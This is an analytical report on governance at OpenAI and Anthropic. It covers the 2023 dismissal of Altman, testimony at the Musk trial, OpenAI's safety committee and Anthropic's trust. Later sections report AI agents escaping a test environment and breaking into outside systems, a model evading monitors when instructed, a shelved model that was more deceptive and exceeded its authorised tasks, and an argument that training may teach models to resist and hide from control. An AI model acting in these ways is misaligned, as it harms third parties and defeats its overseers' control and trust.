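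Toner and McCauley defended their decision in *The Economist* in May 2024 and argued that AI companies cannot govern themselves (Business Insider). Taylor and Summers replied there that they did not accept Toner and McCauley's account of events. They pointed out that the old board, including Toner and McCauley, had asked them to serve, and that their first act had been to commission an outside review. This fairly answers the suspicion that Altman chose the people who would judge him. But investors had also put Taylor on their list of possible directors that weekend, and he and Summers were reviewing a settlement that had given them their seats.

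### What the trial added, and what the verdict left open

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, accusing it of abandoning its charitable mission to enrich insiders. The trial began in Oakland, California, in late April 2026, and the jury heard more sworn evidence about the dismissal than had been published before.

Toner testified by video that the dismissal had no single cause. She said the directors had acted on a "pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight. McCauley described repeated crises that she attributed to Altman's behaviour. *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told* (Atkins, 2026) reports her concern that other people at the company had begun to lie too. Sutskever confirmed that he had written the memo and said he had signed the staff letter to keep the company from being destroyed.

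Murati's evidence was the most awkward for both sides. Dupré reports in *Under Oath* that she said Altman had not always been candid with her. She also said he told different people opposite things, undermined her and created chaos among the executives. Yet she had wanted him to stay, and had pressed the directors for a fuller explanation of why they had fired him. She said the company was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart".

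Murati repeated this at a Bloomberg conference in June, saying OpenAI would probably have disintegrated if she had not acted quickly to bring Altman back. Toner testified that Murati had waited to see which way the wind was blowing without realising that she was the wind. Both descriptions may be true. Murati was the interim chief executive and the main source of the evidence, so if she had defended the dismissal on the Friday evening, some of the staff might have believed her.

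Altman told the jury, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson", and rejected the testimony that he was dishonest.

Musk's lawyers also called David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, as an expert on nonprofits. He said a board may properly fire a chief executive who is not advancing the mission, and that it cannot accept unreliable information from one. Musk's side alleged that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others it did not need one. Schizer said a board should not tolerate this even if the model turned out to be safe. He had earned at least $300,000 from Musk's side. He was assuming its allegations were true, so his opinion supports the directors' understanding of their duty but is not evidence of what Altman did.

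On 18 May the nine jurors took two hours to decide that Musk had waited too long to sue. Their verdict was advisory, but the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, adopted it and dismissed his claims (OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026)). The court therefore did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. It also did not decide whether Altman had deceived the directors or whether they were right to dismiss him, because nobody had sued over the dismissal. The dismissal came up only as evidence about Altman's honesty and about how much control the nonprofit really had.

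### Did the board fail?

The day after Altman's return, Wade and Bach (2023), in *OpenAI*, a commentary for the business school IMD, saw "desperate amateurishness" in the whole affair. The result supports them. The directors wanted new leadership, but Altman returned as chief executive and some of them left the board. Still, OpenAI's board differs from those that did nothing. Its directors had learned enough to worry and used their power against a popular and successful chief executive, though they failed to make the decision last.

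Many critics of the AI industry think the directors did their duty and that investors and staff overpowered them. Investors and staff did have incentives to do so. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* calls employees with equity, other investors and Microsoft "superstakeholders", and within three days they were all pushing for the same outcome. Sutskever was the only one of the four directors who held shares and the only one who publicly changed sides, though he testified that he was not worried about losing the shares.

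But money does not explain everyone's behaviour. Shear also demanded evidence, though he had been at OpenAI for only hours and had little reason to care about the share sale. The directors never gave the staff any evidence. They may have felt unable to, because most of it had come from Murati, who would have had to go on working with the people it described. The memo already accused Altman of subtly retaliating against her for criticising him.

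Murati's own conduct, however, is evidence that a better explanation would not have saved the decision. She had supplied much of the case against Altman, yet she worked to bring him back because she expected the company to collapse without him. An employee who had read all 52 pages and believed them could have reached the same conclusion. If enough employees thought their colleagues would leave, it hardly mattered whether they thought the directors were right.

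Parts of the memo against Altman were weak. The claims about Y Combinator and Stripe were hearsay, and the section on GPT-4 Turbo depended on Murati's account of what Altman had told her. The central accusation is better supported. Murati repeated it under oath, and Toner and McCauley knew first-hand what the board had and had not heard. Altman denies the charge, and the witnesses are not fully independent, since Murati's complaints had shaped what the directors believed. Even so, it would be hard to call the directors' distrust unreasonable.

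OpenAI's directors still handled the dismissal badly. Nestlé's directors also suspected their chief executive, Freixe, of lying to them, but they had proof and a successor by the time they announced his dismissal, and OpenAI's directors had neither. In their defence, Altman was trying to remove one of them, whereas Freixe could not remove any of Nestlé's directors. During a slow investigation, they might have lost the majority they needed to act on its findings.

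Preparation would probably have won over Shear, and perhaps a few senior managers. It is less likely to have kept the staff, with the share sale pending and Microsoft offering to hire Altman. Before acting, the directors would have needed to know whether Microsoft would hire the people who left and whether Murati would support the board in public, but they seem to have found out only when everyone else did.

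IAI's *We need to democratize AI* raises a different objection, that four people who had barely explained themselves should not have held such power. It favors a form of governance with a better claim to represent humanity. The reversal did not meet that objection, because the people who held the directors to account were employees and investors with a stake in the company's value. Humanity in general had no more say than before.

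### What the directors won

Altman's return was a defeat for the directors who had dismissed him, though not quite a complete one. He had insisted that every director who supported his removal should go, but D'Angelo stayed. Altman remained off the board for nearly four months, until March 2024, and Brockman lost the chairmanship.

The new board adopted governance guidelines, a stricter conflict-of-interest policy and an anonymous whistleblower hotline. It also created more board committees, and a safety committee followed. The hotline addressed a weakness, because in 2023 employees' complaints about Altman had reached the independent directors mainly through two senior executives. None of these changes made it harder for the staff to leave.

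Microsoft, which had offered Altman a job during the dispute, now had a non-voting observer at board meetings. Of the three directors who joined with Altman in March, Sue Desmond-Hellmann had led the Gates Foundation, Nicole Seligman had been Sony's general counsel, and Fidji Simo ran the grocery-delivery company Instacart. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI at the time, testified in 2026 that she had worried because the new board's members did not have the same kind of safety experience as the old ones.

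## OpenAI's safety committee and Anthropic's trust, 2024 to 2026

OpenAI's board tried and failed to remove Altman in November 2023. The directors who took over afterwards set up a Safety and Security Committee, which can now stop the company from releasing an AI model. At Anthropic, trustees with no financial stake in the company elect most of the directors. Both companies held back models or training on safety grounds in 2026. OpenAI's committee has formally asked for two delays, according to its chair. In the other cases, management announced the restraint, and the overseers' role is unclear.

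### How the committee got its power

OpenAI (2024) announced the committee on 28 May 2024. Bret Taylor, the chairman of the board, led it. At first the committee was not independent, because Altman was one of its four members, and it could only make recommendations to the full board.

In September 2024, Altman left the committee, and Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. According to Fortune (2024), the committee could now supervise the safety evaluations of new models and delay a launch until the company had dealt with the committee's concerns. In an Associated Press interview carried by UNB, a Bangladeshi news agency, Kolter said the committee considers "the entire spectrum of safety", from weapons of mass destruction to chatbots that harm their users' mental health.

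### What the attorneys general required

In 2024 OpenAI planned to free its business from the nonprofit's control. State attorneys general supervise charities, and under Delaware law the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which for OpenAI means all of humanity. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began a review in October 2024. After she and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, pressed the company, it agreed to leave the nonprofit in charge of a new public benefit corporation, a business with a public purpose written into its charter. The nonprofit is now called the OpenAI Foundation.

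Both attorneys general let the restructuring go ahead in October 2025, on conditions set out in Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). The main ones for the committee are:

- It remains a committee of the foundation, and a contract must give it "an effective approval right" over what the company does on safety and security.
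- It can demand safeguards or halt a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release.
- Its chair may not be a director of the company, but may attend every meeting of the company's board and must receive the same information as the directors.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and not the financial interests of shareholders.
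- Within a year, at least one more foundation director must serve only on the foundation's board.

California can take disputes over its agreement with OpenAI to a court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement alone. OpenAI's managers would therefore risk a lawsuit from the state if they defied the safety committee. Axon's ethics board never had this protection.

The weak point is the foundation's board. The foundation controls the company only as long as it keeps a special class of shares, which it can decide to give up. Nearly all the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so the safety committee would be asking people to overrule decisions they may have helped make.

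Critics doubted from the start that the foundation would use its powers. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the foundation's control was "illusory" because no one had seen it impose its values on the business. A commentary in Verfassungsblog (2026), a forum for legal scholars, found little reason to think the foundation would restrain the profit motive better than the old nonprofit had.

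The attorneys general restrained OpenAI by making it drop its original plan. OpenAI had not appointed or paid them, just as Johns Hopkins had not appointed or paid the federal office that halted its research. But they negotiated for a year, so they weren't deciding under the pressure of a crisis.

### Two formal delays

Kolter testified in May 2026, in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models" (Lopatto and Field, 2026, in The Verge). He said its questions, or its requests for more data before the final review, had delayed models on many other occasions. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that includes lawyers and campaigners who opposed the restructuring, he also said the company had not pushed back.

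This is sworn evidence that the committee has used its power and that OpenAI complied, and it answers part of Weissman's objection. It is hard to know how much, because Kolter's published testimony does not identify the models or give the length of the delays. A week's wait for missing test results would count the same as the loss of a major launch. The lack of pushback may mean that managers accepted the committee's authority, or that the committee asked only for things they could easily give.

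### What the committee knew about the break-ins

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into other organisations' computer systems. A monitoring tool had flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, but the staff on call decided they did not need to stop the test, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

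Nobody has said publicly whether the committee heard about that warning, or about earlier failures to contain the agents. If it didn't, its power to halt a release was no help. It is also unclear whether its powers covered the test, because the agents were not part of a public release. The agreements extend to how OpenAI develops models, but the contract that defines the committee's approval right is not public.

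The committee's role after the disclosure is a little clearer. OpenAI (2026) said the committee was overseeing the company's review of the incident and receiving regular briefings on new security controls, which were slowing research. OpenAI also asked two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse what the agents had done, but Fortune (2026) reported that it limited them to the events of 7 to 13 July. That period left out the June warning, so the outside analysis could not show whether somebody should have alerted the committee earlier.

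The committee's members work part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company. When a lawyer at the Musk trial asked about safety researchers at the foundation, Taylor described it as a "grantmaking organization" and said the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". Yet the California agreement requires the company to give the foundation reasonable staff and resources free of charge, and if the two disagree about what the foundation needs, the foundation's board decides. So if the committee is short of staff, the foundation could probably have fixed that by asking the company for more.

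For now, the committee depends on safety staff who answer to management. In August the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had broken up the team that assessed whether its models posed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said the people leading the work all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). Under either account, most of what the committee reads comes from the managers whose work it checks.

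### The release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's next big model, Astra, brought the committee close to a crisis as this report uses the term. In early August the company said it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" abilities to carry out cyberattacks. It expanded its safety tests and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

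OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six weeks after disclosing the break-ins. Its *Safety overview* (2026) confirmed that Astra was the company's first model to reach the critical level and described extra protections against misuse. OpenAI reported that Astra behaved better than its predecessor, with about half as many serious warnings in a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks, but was harder to monitor. When testers told the model to evade the company's monitors, it sometimes succeeded.

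Not For Private Gain objected to the order in which OpenAI acted. The company's safety rules, last revised in April 2025, contained no safeguards for models at the critical level, because OpenAI had intended to write them before any model reached that level. It was still working on them in August 2026.

凤凰网's *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026), a Chinese news report, says the committee has the final say over new models, including Astra. The committee therefore presumably approved the release, or at least chose not to stop it. The new protections may have satisfied it, and some of them may have been its idea, so the release does not show that it gave in. But the safety overview does not mention the committee, and as of 10 September Kolter had not commented publicly on the break-ins, so outsiders cannot tell whether any approval was considered or reluctant.

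### Why Paul Christiano joined

On 9 September the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee. From 2017 to 2021 Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend, and he then founded a nonprofit that works on the same problem. He also advises the US government's centre for testing AI models, where he will take no part in matters involving OpenAI or in evaluating any company's models. He was previously one of Anthropic's first trustees.

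Satisfaction with OpenAI was not his reason for joining. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over the next three, and called these estimates subjective. He argued that AI may soon do AI research by itself, so that each improvement produces more and better researchers and progress becomes very fast. He also argued that companies train their models to earn as much reward as they can, which may teach the models to resist human control and hide their resistance.

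Christiano wrote that neither the industry nor OpenAI was on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He joined because he thought OpenAI could reduce it significantly if the company "rises to the occasion". He added that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that the world should judge AI developers by behaviour that outsiders can verify.

He attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer, so his appointment seems to meet the condition about a second foundation-only director, seven weeks before the deadline. However, California's text refers to a "current" director, which might mean one already serving in 2025.

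Christiano gives the committee technical knowledge that it would otherwise have to get from the company. He also gives it some leverage, because people would notice if a director who had published his fears about the company resigned. The Axon case suggests that resigning works best if others leave too. His own standard is awkward, though, because the committee publishes no decisions that outsiders could verify.

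### Who decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra?

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Jain explained that it had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). The *Wall Street Journal* had reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

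The public record does not show whether the committee or management made this decision. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* attributes it only to OpenAI. Jain's staff may have run the tests and persuaded other managers to drop the model before it reached the committee. The committee may have refused it at the final review. Or managers may have withdrawn it because they expected the committee to refuse it.

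An executive gave the explanation and referred to the company's own standards, which suggests that management made the decision, though statements made after the event are weak evidence. We could be sure if we knew whether managers had submitted the model for final review and, if so, what they recommended.

OpenAI missed its planned October launch because it shelved the model, but it kept its place in the market. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, as Zvi Mowshowitz recorded in *AI #195* (2026).

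### The letter from three dismissed researchers

In early October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Fires 3 Safety Researchers in Dispute Over AI Risks* (2026) that the company cited a "breach of trust" and that the three had accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety.

The following week they wrote to the committee and two internal advisory groups. Two of the three had worked on the investigation of the break-ins, which the committee was overseeing. In their letter, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, answered several allegations:

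- Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, and said he had followed OpenAI's policies on outside groups as they then stood. The company was still writing those policies during the investigation.
- Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable. He said that board members and senior executives knew about this and that he had removed sensitive details before sharing anything.
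- Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. She said she had asked for its removal, that the IT department had failed to act, and that when she opened a sensitive message by accident she told the executive within minutes.

All three denied leaking information about new model designs to a news site. They also said nobody at OpenAI had asked them about a rumour that they had shared a memo meant for the board.

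These accounts are detailed, but they come from people defending themselves, and OpenAI's public explanation is too short to check them against. The committee has reason to care even if OpenAI was right to dismiss all three, because most of what it could learn independently of management would come from safety staff and outside evaluators. The researchers warned that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak, because nobody knew which contacts with outsiders were still allowed.

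The letter's requests are that OpenAI keep Altman's public promise of 12 September to give independent evaluators access like that of employees, stop making models harder to monitor, and write clear rules for working with outside safety groups. They do not include giving the dismissed staff their jobs back. It is unclear whether the committee replied. The third request seems to fall within the committee's authority over safety practices, but the dismissals may not, and that may depend on a contract that OpenAI has not published.

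Karl Koch, who helps whistleblowers at AI companies, argued in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026) that the dismissals exposed the danger of relying on companies to regulate themselves. He was responding to a September accord between President Trump and technology executives that calls for audits and board oversight. Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force, according to *OpenAI Defends Safety Record Amid Hack Fallout as Trump Touts AI Self-Regulation* (2026). Under the accord, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

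### How Anthropic's trust works

Anthropic described its Long-Term Benefit Trust in September 2023, two months before OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. The trustees hold a special class of shares that lets them elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors. The number of directors they could elect was to grow in stages, as time passed and the company raised more money, to a majority of the board.

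Anthropic chose the first five trustees, who could have no financial stake in the company. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, whereas Meta still chooses the trustees who fund its Oversight Board.

The trust elected Jay Kreps, who runs the software company Confluent, in 2024 and Reed Hastings, a founder of Netflix, in 2025. In April 2026 it added Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, which gave its appointees a majority of the board. All three are experienced executives, and none is known mainly for work on AI safety. They may be better prepared than OpenAI's directors were in 2023 to replace a chief executive without wrecking the company, but they may also be less inclined to try.

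A large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent, a risk that Novo Nordisk's foundation does not face. Anthropic defended this provision as a safeguard in case an untested arrangement went wrong. The remaining protection depends on the size of the required majority and on who holds the votes, and Anthropic's 2023 description did not state how large it must be.

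The trust also lacks the most useful power of OpenAI's committee, the power to halt a model. To stop a release, the trustees would have to persuade the directors or replace some of them, which is slow in a crisis that lasts days. Under the safety policy Anthropic adopted in October 2024, the chief executive and a designated safety officer decided whether to go ahead with a powerful model. They told the board and the trust before proceeding, which gave the trustees time to object.

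Control of the board would not keep staff from leaving or lenders from worrying, as OpenAI's old directors discovered. Restraint would also be expensive for Anthropic. In a securities filing of 2 November 2026, it disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter…* (2026). Anthropic needs new models to sell to meet commitments of that size.

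### Did the trust have a part in the training delay?

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next large model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes AI more capable. Smaller-scale research continues. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

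Amodei presented this as the company's decision. It is not publicly known whether the trustees asked for it, approved it or only heard about it. The directors they elected could have pressed for a delay in a board meeting, and the announcement would have looked the same to outsiders. But Amodei had publicly argued for slowing down, which is an obvious explanation for the decision, and there is no evidence yet that the trust was involved.

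The delay may also be too short to test anyone's resolve. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The pause on releases could hurt Anthropic more, depending on how long the filters take.

In both September and November, a company gave up something it had planned. That is stronger evidence of restraint than a statement of good intentions, and it counts against critics who expect AI companies never to hold back. It does not show that overseers can make them hold back, because in each case managers may have changed their minds on their own.

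The difference matters most when a pause ends. If Anthropic's managers chose the delay, they can start training in January, or earlier if a rival pulls ahead, without asking anyone. If OpenAI's committee had refused GPT-6.1 Astra, managers would have needed its approval to bring the model back.
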